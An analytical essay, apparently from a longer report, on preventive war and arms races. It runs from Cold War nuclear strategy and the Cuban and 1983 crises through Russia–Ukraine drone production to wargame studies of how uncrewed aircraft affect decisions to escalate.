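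President Harry Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September, calling it a weapon of dictators. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that fear of losing the nuclear advantage kept influencing American strategy until 1954, and that President Dwight Eisenhower shared it. In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race continued indefinitely, the United States might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. The next year he told a press conference that there were all sorts of reasons against preventive war, "moral and political and everything else".

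In December 1954, planners for the National Security Council (1954) drafted a policy statement under which the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war". They did so even though they expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years, and saw no way to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces except an agreement or a large-scale attack. They could accept this danger because they expected the United States to be able to do at least as much damage in return, provided that it protected its own nuclear forces.

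Trachtenberg's evidence strongly suggests that some people in Washington took preventive war seriously. In 1950 the military objections were probably enough to rule it out, because the United States could not have won quickly. Preventive war was more tempting in 1953 and 1954, when the United States had more than a thousand bombs and was barely within reach of Soviet bombers. Moral scruples and the danger to allies well within Soviet range probably mattered more in those years.

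### Why Stalin waited

Stalin was far behind in nuclear weapons in 1945 but expected to catch up, and by the logic of preventive war a state in that position should wait. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he signed a decree that turned the small Soviet atomic project into a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did so only three years later, in November 1955.

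Until the Soviet Union had a useful number of atomic bombs, it could use its army as a deterrent instead. It could not hit American cities, but it could threaten to occupy Western Europe, and the American war plan Offtackle shows that planners took this threat seriously. The Soviet Union also strengthened its air defences against American bombers.

The early steps of the argument about leads fit this period well. Stalin feared that the United States would use its atomic bomb to pressure him, and he built up his own arms in response. He also became less willing to compromise, because he thought any concession would look weak and bring more demands. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the post-war relationship more tense, but also made Soviet policy more cautious. In January 1950 Stalin agreed to help North Korea invade the South, but Holloway attributes this more to the communist victory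 in China than to the Soviet bomb.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the American lead in AI with the atomic monopoly and warns that China might act first unless it trusts the United States to restrain itself. This overstates the importance of trust. Stalin had little faith in American restraint but did not attack, because he could not defeat the United States and his position would improve if he waited. Ferguson's warning would apply better to a country that expected the gap to keep widening.

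### The missiles in Cuba

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans thought they were falling behind in missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting. Eisenhower doubted it, since photographs from American spy planes showed no sign of a rapidly growing Soviet missile force, and by the summer of 1961 satellite photographs had confirmed that the United States was ahead. In 1962 the United States had 203 intercontinental missiles and 144 on submarines, while the Soviet Union had 36 and 72. The United States also had more long-range bombers, and bases close to Soviet territory.

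That May, Khrushchev decided to send medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba. The plan called for 40 launchers, which would have more than doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit the United States. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had tried to invade in 1961. But the force was to include 50,000 troops, bombers and eventually a submarine base, and Holloway judges from this that improving the Soviet position against the United States was the more important aim.

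The deployment was a faster way for the Soviet Union to catch up, because it would take months, while building enough intercontinental missiles would take years. Although it involved no attack, it brought the two countries close to war. After American intelligence discovered the sites on 15 October, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers discussed air strikes and an invasion before choosing a naval blockade. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Nobody could enforce these promises, but both governments kept them.

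The Cuban missile crisis suggests that governments may risk nuclear war even when no decisive advantage is at stake. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a sign that a nuclear power might risk war to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage, but the Soviet missiles would not have provided one. The United States would still have been well ahead, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told his colleagues that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. Kennedy was mainly concerned with American credibility and with his own public warnings to Khrushchev.

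### How a second strike changes the argument

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Suppose a leader has 1,000 nuclear weapons and a laggard has 100. The leader attacks first and destroys 95 of the laggard's weapons. The laggard fires the remaining five, the leader's defences stop one, and the other four each hit a city. In 1954 Winston Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would obliterate several million people in London. So even a first strike this successful would be a disaster for the attacker.

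The damage a nuclear leader would suffer in a war depends on how many of its rival's weapons survive its attack, and only loosely on the size of its own lead. Building another 1,000 weapons hardly improves its position, because more warheads do little to help it find the rival's last five. This is why the American advantage of eight to one in 1962 was much less useful than it might seem.

Second-strike capabilities weaken the argument about leads in three ways. The leader cannot credibly threaten all-out war over ordinary disputes, so the laggard does not have to give way in all of them. The laggard also has less need to believe the leader's promises, because its survival depends on weapons it controls. Finally, attacking now would not solve the laggard's decline, because the leader can retaliate too.

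The threat of nuclear retaliation can prevent an attack even if retaliation is far from certain. In the earlier example of two states disputing a strait, the declining state attacked as long as war cost it less than 5. If an ordinary war costs 2 and nuclear retaliation would cost a further 50, a 6 per cent chance of retaliation raises the expected cost of war to 5. At any higher risk, the declining state does not attack, however steep its decline.

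Nuclear weapons that cannot survive an attack give a country a strong incentive to strike first if it thinks war is coming. The United States and the Soviet Union were both in this position in the 1950s, when they relied on bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Holloway gives several reasons why neither struck first. A pre-emptive attack required accurate warning, and acting on a false alarm would start an unnecessary war. Neither government believed it could escape retaliation altogether. The leaders also thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and each knew the others thought so too. During the 1960s both countries put more missiles in hardened underground silos and on submarines, where they were much harder to destroy.

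But neither government accepted its vulnerability as permanent. Each built missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, hunted the other's submarines and studied missile defences. A technological lead could therefore still alarm the side that was behind, as it did in the early 1980s.

### The Soviet lag in electronics

At the start of the 1980s the Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States but was falling behind in computers. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, was the best-known officer to warn about the consequences. In a May 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, he said that long-range precision weapons, unmanned aircraft and new electronic control systems were making conventional weapons almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction. American engineers were already testing systems that used radar to find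 tank columns far behind the front and guide missiles to them. Such weapons threatened the Soviet advantage in tanks, which had helped offset American strengths since 1945.

This is the closest Cold War parallel to a race in AI. The Soviet Union had built its own atomic bomb with the help of a secret project and spies, but it could not copy a whole computer industry that way. In 1992, the American journalist Leslie Gelb recalled that Ogarkov had told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union would never catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and had wondered whether that was possible without a political one. Gelb's account is late and unconfirmed, but it fits what Ogarkov said in public.

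On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Even a leaky defence could threaten the Soviet second-strike capability if it only had to stop the warheads that survived an American attack. Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and the defence stops 90 per cent of those fired. If the Soviet Union fires first, 1,000 get through. If an American attack has already destroyed 95 per cent of the Soviet warheads, only 50 get through. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to disarm his country. Soviet scientists were less worried, and thought decoys and other cheap countermeasures could defeat the system.

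### The war scare of 1983

Soviet intelligence had been running Operation RYaN since 1981, with officers abroad looking for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and later that month a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. In November NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes.

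Some good evidence indicates that the exercise alarmed Moscow. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that KGB headquarters sent an urgent message about a supposed alert at American bases. Soviet units in East Germany armed some of their aircraft with nuclear bombs. In a secret 1990 report, released in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The board also described a KGB computer model that measured Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB regarded 60 per cent as safe and 40 per cent as dangerously inferior, and by about 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45 per cent.

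Other evidence suggests that the scare was much smaller. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues from Soviet bloc records that the bloc's intelligence services recognised Able Archer as an exercise. Some senior Soviet officers later said they did not remember it. By Gordievsky's own account, Moscow had asked KGB officers abroad for warning signs, so they reported signs they did not believe in.

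Most likely, Soviet leaders had a real but general fear of an American first strike, and some units took precautions in November 1983. There is no good evidence that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering an attack, or any sign that Ogarkov or his colleagues proposed a preventive war over the lag in electronics. The danger was that Soviet leaders would strike first because they believed an American attack was imminent, and an exercise or a false alarm could have led them to believe that at any time.

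As it declined, the Soviet Union eventually accepted peace on far worse terms than it had once enjoyed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, negotiated large cuts in nuclear weapons, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without using his army to save them. This restraint is a strong counterexample to the claim that a state will attack if it has fallen behind and sees no way to catch up. It fits the general theory of preventive war better, because a war with NATO would probably have destroyed the Soviet Union.

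### Nuclear weapons, borders and luck

The usual explanation for the long peace is that both sides had nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller disagreed in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), arguing that the superpowers were broadly satisfied with what they had held since 1945 and that the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter another. His account is more convincing for the first post-war years, when the Soviet Union had few or no nuclear bombs and neither side wanted a new war.

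The explanation that everyone was satisfied with the borders works less well for Berlin. West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, where Soviet forces were overwhelmingly stronger. In 1958 and again in 1961, Khrushchev set a six-month deadline for changing the city's status, and both times he failed to follow through. His demands would have had little force if everyone had been satisfied with the borders. Holloway attributes his retreat to the common knowledge that a nuclear war was unacceptable.

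Conflicts between other nuclear powers suggest that both explanations are partly right. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites. In 1999 India and Pakistan fought for weeks in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Nuclear weapons probably helped keep these conflicts small, but they did not prevent fighting over a disputed border.

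Nuclear deterrence would carry over to an AI race between the United States and China unless AI made either country's nuclear weapons vulnerable, and whether it would is disputed. Satisfaction with existing borders would not carry over, because China claims Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson thinks that if China feared the American lead, its most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait, perhaps without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. This would resemble Khrushchev's attempt to offset the American lead by putting missiles in Cuba, and the American response could be just as dangerous.

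Luck also played a part. During the Cuban crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and American planners did not know that Soviet troops on the island had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. That is true if the yearly risk stays above some minimum, but the risk could instead fall over time. The peace from 1945 to 1989 does not show how large the risk was. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent each year, the superpowers would have had a 64 per cent chance of avoiding it for those 44 years, compared with 41 per cent at a yearly risk of 2 per cent and about 10 per cent at 5 per cent.

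Part of the luck in October 1962 was that Kennedy had time to think. The missiles in Cuba were not yet ready to fire, so he could spend nearly a week discussing his response in private. On the first day he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike, and he might have ordered one if he had needed to decide that evening.

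## Drone production in the war between Russia and Ukraine

The Cold War offers little evidence about a production race once fighting starts, because the superpowers never used their arsenals against each other. The best evidence about cheap robotic weapons comes from the war that began when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Both countries have built large drone industries since then, each has held the lead at some point, and each has used its new weapons to widen the war. Neither had a large drone industry at the time of the invasion, so the war cannot show whether a drone race leads to war.

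### How many drones each side makes

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small craft that a pilot steers into a target using an on-board camera, usually within about 20 kilometres. They often cost around $500. Ukraine turned to them in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells, according to a statement by its National Security and Defence Council in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Long-range drones fly hundreds of kilometres to a fixed target. The best known is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia began firing at Ukraine in autumn 2022 and now builds itself under the name Geran. It costs $20,000 to $70,000, according to *Мащабно производство*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud.

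Almost every figure for total output comes from one side or the other in the war. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, once met disbelief when he promised a million drones a year and now claims ten million. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gives a lower figure in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), and the independent estimates in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026) are lower still. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, described Russia's plan for 2026 in *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) gives an estimate of Russia's actual output.

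| Year | Country | Drones | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ukraine | over 2 million, all types | Ukrainian officials |
| 2024 | Russia | over 1.5 million, all types | President Vladimir Putin |
| 2025 | Ukraine | about 4 million, air and sea | independent analysts |
| 2026 | Ukraine | 5–6 million, air and sea | independent analysts |
| 2026 | Ukraine | 8–9 million, FPVs only | Firsov |
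| 2026 | Ukraine | 10 million, all types | Zelensky |
| 2026 | Russia | 7.3 million, FPVs only (plan) | Syrskyi |
| 2026 | Russia | 1.2–1.8 million, all types | Ukrainian intelligence |

The two figures for Russia in 2026 both come from the Ukrainian side and differ by a factor of at least four, so nobody outside the two governments can be sure which country makes more FPVs. Figures for interceptors, the small drones that destroy other drones in flight, are even less reliable. UA.News reports that Ukraine makes more bombers and interceptors than FPVs, which would bring its total to more than 16 million, well above Zelensky's own claim.

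Long-range drones are easier to count because each government reports how many it shoots down. In January 2026, Syrskyi said that Russia was making 404 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to launch up to 1,000 a day, according to *Russia intends to launch up to 1,000 drones over Ukraine every day*. Russia launched 1,567 drones in its largest attack, on 13–14 May, but its average is far below 1,000 a day. In *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, Owl Insight (2026) counted 6,421 launches in November, or 214 a night. About 2,800 of these were jet-powered, fewer than the 6,500 that Ukraine's prime minister had warned were possible (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*).

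If Russia had been making 404 drones a day, it would also have had about 6,000 left over each month. Yet UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts Russia's whole stock of propeller-driven attack drones at about 10,000. Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) gives a more believable number, a Russian order for just over 100,000 drones in 2026. If these are all long-range drones, that is about 275 a day.

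Ukraine now launches more long-range drones than Russia. It overtook Russia in March 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). The Russian defence ministry claimed to shoot down 118 Ukrainian drones a day at the start of the year and more than 500 a day in November, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The ministry's reports may exaggerate Ukraine's lead, because the regions they name most often lie on the border, where many of the drones could be short-range.

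### How a lead is won and lost

Ukrainian major Andrii Tkachuk says in 24 Kanal's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026) that Ukraine lost its advantage in drones in 2025. In January 2026 Syrskyi thought the two sides were level in producing drones other than Shaheds, and by May he thought Ukraine's advantage in FPVs was growing. Officers may slant such judgements to suit the moment, but the technology makes quick reversals likely.

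An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, and it crashes if a jammer drowns out the signal. The drone's makers can switch to another frequency, which works until the enemy builds a jammer for that one too. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one side makes twice as many drones as the other and both hit their targets 40 per cent of the time. If a new jammer cuts the success rate of the larger producer's drones to 15 per cent, including those already stockpiled, that side will score fewer hits than its rival.

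Some drones avoid jamming by unspooling a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's signal, though the spool adds weight and the cable can snag or break. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale, in 2024. Ukraine caught up partly by studying wreckage, and RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026) describes a Czech company that supplies Ukraine with fibre-optic FPV drones based on technology from captured Russian ones.

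Some drones in the war use AI terminal guidance, in which software recognises the target and steers the last stretch of the flight without the pilot. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet attack drones carry American-designed Nvidia modules for this purpose. It adds that the war has cut development cycles from years to months, though neither side has yet fielded a fully autonomous swarm.

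The two countries have organised production differently. Ukraine has been approving two or three new models every day in 2026, while Russia picks the designs that work best and builds them in bulk, as Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, describes. Ukraine's method gives it more chances to find something the enemy cannot yet stop. Russia's suits a weapon such as the jet-powered Geran, which went from experiments to 3,000 a month in about two and a half years, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. (Another UNITED24 Media report gives 2,000 a month.)

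Both industries depend on foreign parts, especially from China. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. The jet-powered Geran-4 also used a Chinese engine until Russia reportedly removed it in an update in autumn 2026. Ukraine's council says the country now makes components itself, but its FPV makers long relied on Chinese motors, batteries and flight controllers. China began restricting exports of drones and parts in 2023, and in 2025 Zelensky complained that it had stopped selling Mavic camera drones to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia. A supplier outside the war can therefore shift the balance of drone production through its export decisions.

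Ukraine also needs foreign money to make drones. Its defence ministry said in October 2026 that drone orders had grown 5.5-fold in a year and deliveries almost 3.7-fold, and it gave foreign partners part of the credit. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) adds that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused. Ukraine's factories could evidently have made more drones earlier with more funding.

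A state can fall behind in drone production within a year and recover within a year or two, much faster than in older arms industries. Kancs (2025) estimates in *European Defence Readiness* that Europe would need about 16 years at maximum output to rebuild its tank stocks to their 1990 level. A decline in drone production may therefore look temporary, which on Levy's account weakens the motive for preventive war. The exception would be a state that had lost access to parts, as Japan lost access to oil.

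### Who escalated, the side ahead or the side behind

The table lists six steps that depended on drone production.

| Step | Taken by | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed attacks on cities and power stations, autumn 2022 | Russia | ahead in long-range weapons |
| Mass use of FPVs, 2023 | Ukraine | behind in artillery shells |
| Attack on the drone plant at Yelabuga, April 2024 | Ukraine | behind in long-range drones |
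| Drones in Polish airspace, September 2025 | Russia | ahead in long-range drones |
| Record attack with 1,567 drones, May 2026 | Russia | probably behind in long-range drones |
| More attacks on refineries, autumn 2026 | Ukraine | ahead in long-range drones |

The side that was ahead took three of these six steps, and the side that was behind took the other three. A different list could give a different count, but it would be hard to compile one in which only the side that was behind escalated. Both sides tended to use a weapon more widely as soon as they had enough of it.

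The attack on Yelabuga fits the argument about laggards best. Russia builds Shahed-type drones in the Alabuga industrial zone there, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine could not match the plant's output, so it loaded light aircraft with explosives and flew them there by remote control. In the earlier stock-and-production example, a state with this problem had good reason to attack its rival's factories. But the aircraft hit a workers' hostel, and Russian production kept rising. North Korea has since agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the site, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Russia has attacked Ukrainian plants too, but more than 160 companies make FPV drones in Ukraine, many of them small, so no single strike can do much harm.

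Refineries are easier targets than drone factories because they are large, full of fuel and impossible to move. Oil and gas sites accounted for nearly half of the deep strikes recorded in November 2026, and the strikes affected about 60 per cent of Russia's refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), though "affected" covers anything from a brief fire to a long shutdown. Kryzhanivska reports that Zelensky promised in October to hit more refineries in retaliation for Russian air attacks meant to drive people out of Kyiv and other cities. Russia in turn stepped up its attacks on the Ukrainian power grid as winter approached.

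Attackers launch larger salvos partly to use up the defenders' ammunition and attention. Suppose air defences can shoot down 500 drones in a night. If the attacker sends 600, 100 get through, and if it sends 700, 200 do, so sending a sixth more drones doubles the damage. This may be why Russia sometimes holds back for several days and then launches a single large wave.

The drone war has been most likely to draw in another nuclear power when drones have entered NATO airspace. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia denied having planned any attack on Polish targets, and the incident did not escalate further. Even if the incursion was accidental, such accidents become more common as production rises, because some share of drones will always go off course.

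Ukraine and its backers have applied most of the pressure on suppliers, both when Ukraine was behind and when it was ahead. The United States and the European Union have sanctioned Chinese firms for supplying Russia's drone makers. So far this has led to trade disputes but no military confrontation.

Drone production may also have made the war harder to end. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and other attack drones in 2027, according to documents Zelensky described (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Ukraine wants to double its drone output to 20 million. If each government expects to be stronger relative to the other next year, both will prefer to wait before accepting terms, although they cannot both be right. Syrskyi gave the Ukrainian side of this reasoning in January: "no one will negotiate with the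 weak." In November, the first American-mediated talks in nine months made little progress, though the two governments had many other reasons to disagree.

### Attack and defence

On the ground, drones have mainly helped the defender. In January 2026 Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Serhii Boiev, described a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep, which he hoped to extend to 100. Firsov says that Russian assault groups, which once had dozens of people, now often have only a few. Ukraine's security council attributes about 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPV drones. This takes enormous numbers of drones. In October 2026 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces claimed to have hit 64,807 targets in about 151,500 strike sorties, or one for every 2.3 sorties, according to UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026). Nobody can check these claims independently.

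Drones protect whoever holds the ground, including an invader. They make it just as hard for Ukraine to retake territory as for Russia to seize more. This might encourage a government to attack if it thought it could seize territory quickly and then hold it with drones.

The attacker has done better in the air. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says in Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, about 10 per cent of drones get through and hit their targets. If the 15,848 drones that Russia claimed to have shot down in November were the other 90 per cent, about 1,760 got through. One recent attack reached a refinery in Omsk, some 2,500 kilometres from the border. Russia is too large to defend everywhere, and its air defences were built to stop aircraft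 and missiles.

Shooting down drones with missiles also costs far more than the drones themselves. At Trud's prices, the 6,421 drones that Russia launched in November would have cost between $130 million and $450 million, or less if many were decoys. The same money would buy 30 to 110 American Patriot missiles at roughly $4 million each. Ukraine therefore relies on guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones. In October it stopped 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), so a jet drone was about three times as likely to get through. By the last week of November, Ukraine was stopping 77 per cent of the jet drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, so Russia's new advantage was already shrinking.

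Deep strikes can burn refineries and black out cities, but they cannot occupy territory, and neither government has given in because of them. This matters for the argument about preventive war, because Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 each had a plan that seemed to promise quick success. The ground fighting in Ukraine should make such plans less believable, though a surprise drone attack might make them more believable again. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Even this very successful raid did not come close to deciding the war.

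Kempkey and colleagues are close to certain that wars like this one speed up the development and spread of military AI. Rivals see a weapon work and feel pressure to match it, and if they think it favours the attacker, each may fear that waiting will give the other side the advantage. But they judge the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". One of their reasons is that the defence seems to have the advantage in Ukraine, which should be stabilising. Another is that much of the spending on autonomous weapons may be ordinary modernisation that would have happened anyway.

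Their caution seems right, but their evidence on attack and defence concerns armoured assaults, and the long-range campaigns of 2026 point to the opposite conclusion. Those campaigns may be more relevant than the assaults to two countries that would fight mostly at sea and in the air.

### What does not carry over to the Pacific

Russia and Ukraine share a long land border, whereas the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, too far for most FPV drones to cross. Ukraine's long-range drones could cross it, but they cruise at about 150 kilometres an hour and would take some 50 minutes, during which a ship moving at 20 knots would travel about 30 kilometres. Someone would have to track the ship and redirect the drone in flight, which is unnecessary when the target is a refinery. A 50-kilogram warhead can set fuel tanks alight but would rarely sink a large warship. However,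 Ukraine has sunk several Russian warships with unmanned boats carrying explosives, and similar boats could threaten an invasion fleet approaching Taiwan.

Supplying Taiwan would also be harder. Ukraine receives parts and weapons overland from Poland, while Taiwan is an island that China could try to blockade, and American factories are across the Pacific. A lead in production is worth little if the drones cannot reach the fighting. Russia and Ukraine have also both been able to buy from China, which the United States could hardly expect to do in a war against China. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, warns that mass-producing autonomous drones would require replacements for Chinese components, and that these replacements do not yet exist. Ukraine learned to build and use its drones during the war, and Steckler doubts that the United States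 would have time to do the same.

The largest difference from a war between great powers is that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to the strikes on its refineries, or even to the attack on its bombers, some of which can carry them. In November 2024 it did add a massive cross-border drone attack to the circumstances in which it might consider using them. But Ukraine's drones cannot disarm Russia, whose nuclear missiles are in silos and submarines. In a war between the United States and China, striking a drone factory would mean one nuclear power attacking the other's home territory, and the country attacked might take it for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. American leaders worried about escalation even when Ukraine was doing the shooting, and they did not let it fire ATACMS, a long-range American missile, into Russia until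 well into the war's third year.

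## How robots and AI advice change decisions to use force

Robotic weapons could also lead to war even if the balance of power between states stayed the same. A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may be quicker to start a war. If machines choose targets and AI systems advise commanders, a small clash may grow before anyone can stop it. Researchers have tested parts of this argument on military officers and language models.

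### Cheaper wars

Fearon's example of two players dividing $100 shows why the cost of war matters. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a war, and robots cut each player's cost of fighting from $20 to $5. Each then needs more than $45, rather than $30, to prefer peace, so the range of workable deals shrinks from $40 to $10. Deals still exist, so lower costs do not cause war by themselves, but smaller misjudgments can now prevent agreement. If each side wrongly believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects $40 from war at a cost of $20, and they can still agree. At a cost of $5, each expects $55, and no split satisfies both.

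When war is less destructive, a smaller shift in power can also start one. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a state's chance of winning must drop by about 11 percentage points before the shift can start a war. If war would destroy only a twentieth, a drop of a little over 5 points is enough.

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from the American research institute RAND, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. It sets out a framework for how leaders decide to use force when a new technology is available, and uses it in a game-theoretic model of a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or raising the political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each adds only marginally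 to the incentive for America's competitors to attack the third country.

The dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, more than to make fighting cheaper. Its reasoning is that a rival will hesitate if it believes American forces would come.

The dissertation also found that using robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario, while moral arguments had the most influence. The result for robots is evidence against the idea that voters will support a war if machines do the fighting, but it does not rule out a small effect, and Russians may be guarded with pollsters. The Russian government has also shown that it can start a war without consulting the public. RAND published the dissertation in July 2026, but it was submitted in August 2023,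 before most of the growth in drone production in Russia and Ukraine.

### A machine is easier to lose

When a country's aircraft is shot down, the absence of a crew may help to prevent escalation. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this on 28 people with military experience, divided at random into seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between two fictional countries, Dakastan, an American ally, and its neighbour Katunia. In the scenario, Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, and three that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

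None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. Players on these teams joked about the loss, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. All three other teams recommended strikes, and two also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

There were only seven games, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical significance. But if three of the teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft Katunia shot down, the chance of randomly assigning the crewed aircraft to exactly those three was 1 in 35. In a follow-up survey, 158 American officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with a crewed aircraft whose pilot survived, so the difference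 does not come only from wanting to avenge the dead.

The games ended after a single loss, however, and the drone was an old model that one player called "mostly disposable". The drone teams still worried about looking weak. One threatened force if Katunia shot down another drone, so a second shootdown might have ended differently. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, and that a state with a small fleet would respond this way sooner. In an arms race, the side that produces more drones would therefore tolerate more losses than its rival before escalating.

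### Five shootdowns

Real incidents mostly fit this pattern, though less neatly than the games. The table lists five well-known ones.

| Date | Aircraft lost | Brought down by | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1969 | American spy plane, 31 dead | North Korea | Large naval deployment, no strike |
| October 2015 | Russian drone | Turkey | None in public |
| November 2015 | Russian jet with a crew of two | Turkey | Airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria |
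| June 2019 | American drone | Iran | Strike prepared and called off, cyberattack |
| March 2023 | American drone | Russia | Protests, release of video |

The two losses to Turkey are the best comparison, because they involved the same two countries a month apart. The 1969 case fits the theory poorly, since President Richard Nixon did not strike even though 31 Americans had died. All three crewed-aircraft teams in the wargames were more aggressive than he was, perhaps because military planners only propose options, while a president is responsible for the consequences.

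On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The two countries disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. American forces prepared to strike three sites in response. President Donald Trump wrote the next day that he had called off the attack ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

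The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the drone with keeping the incident from becoming a wider war. This matches the reason Trump gave, but it understates the danger. Preparations had gone much further than anything the drone teams in the wargames recommended, and the decision depended on Trump's judgement alone, late in the evening. An Iranian commander later said that his forces could also have hit a crewed American aircraft nearby but chose not to. If so, Iran fired at the drone partly because it had no crew.

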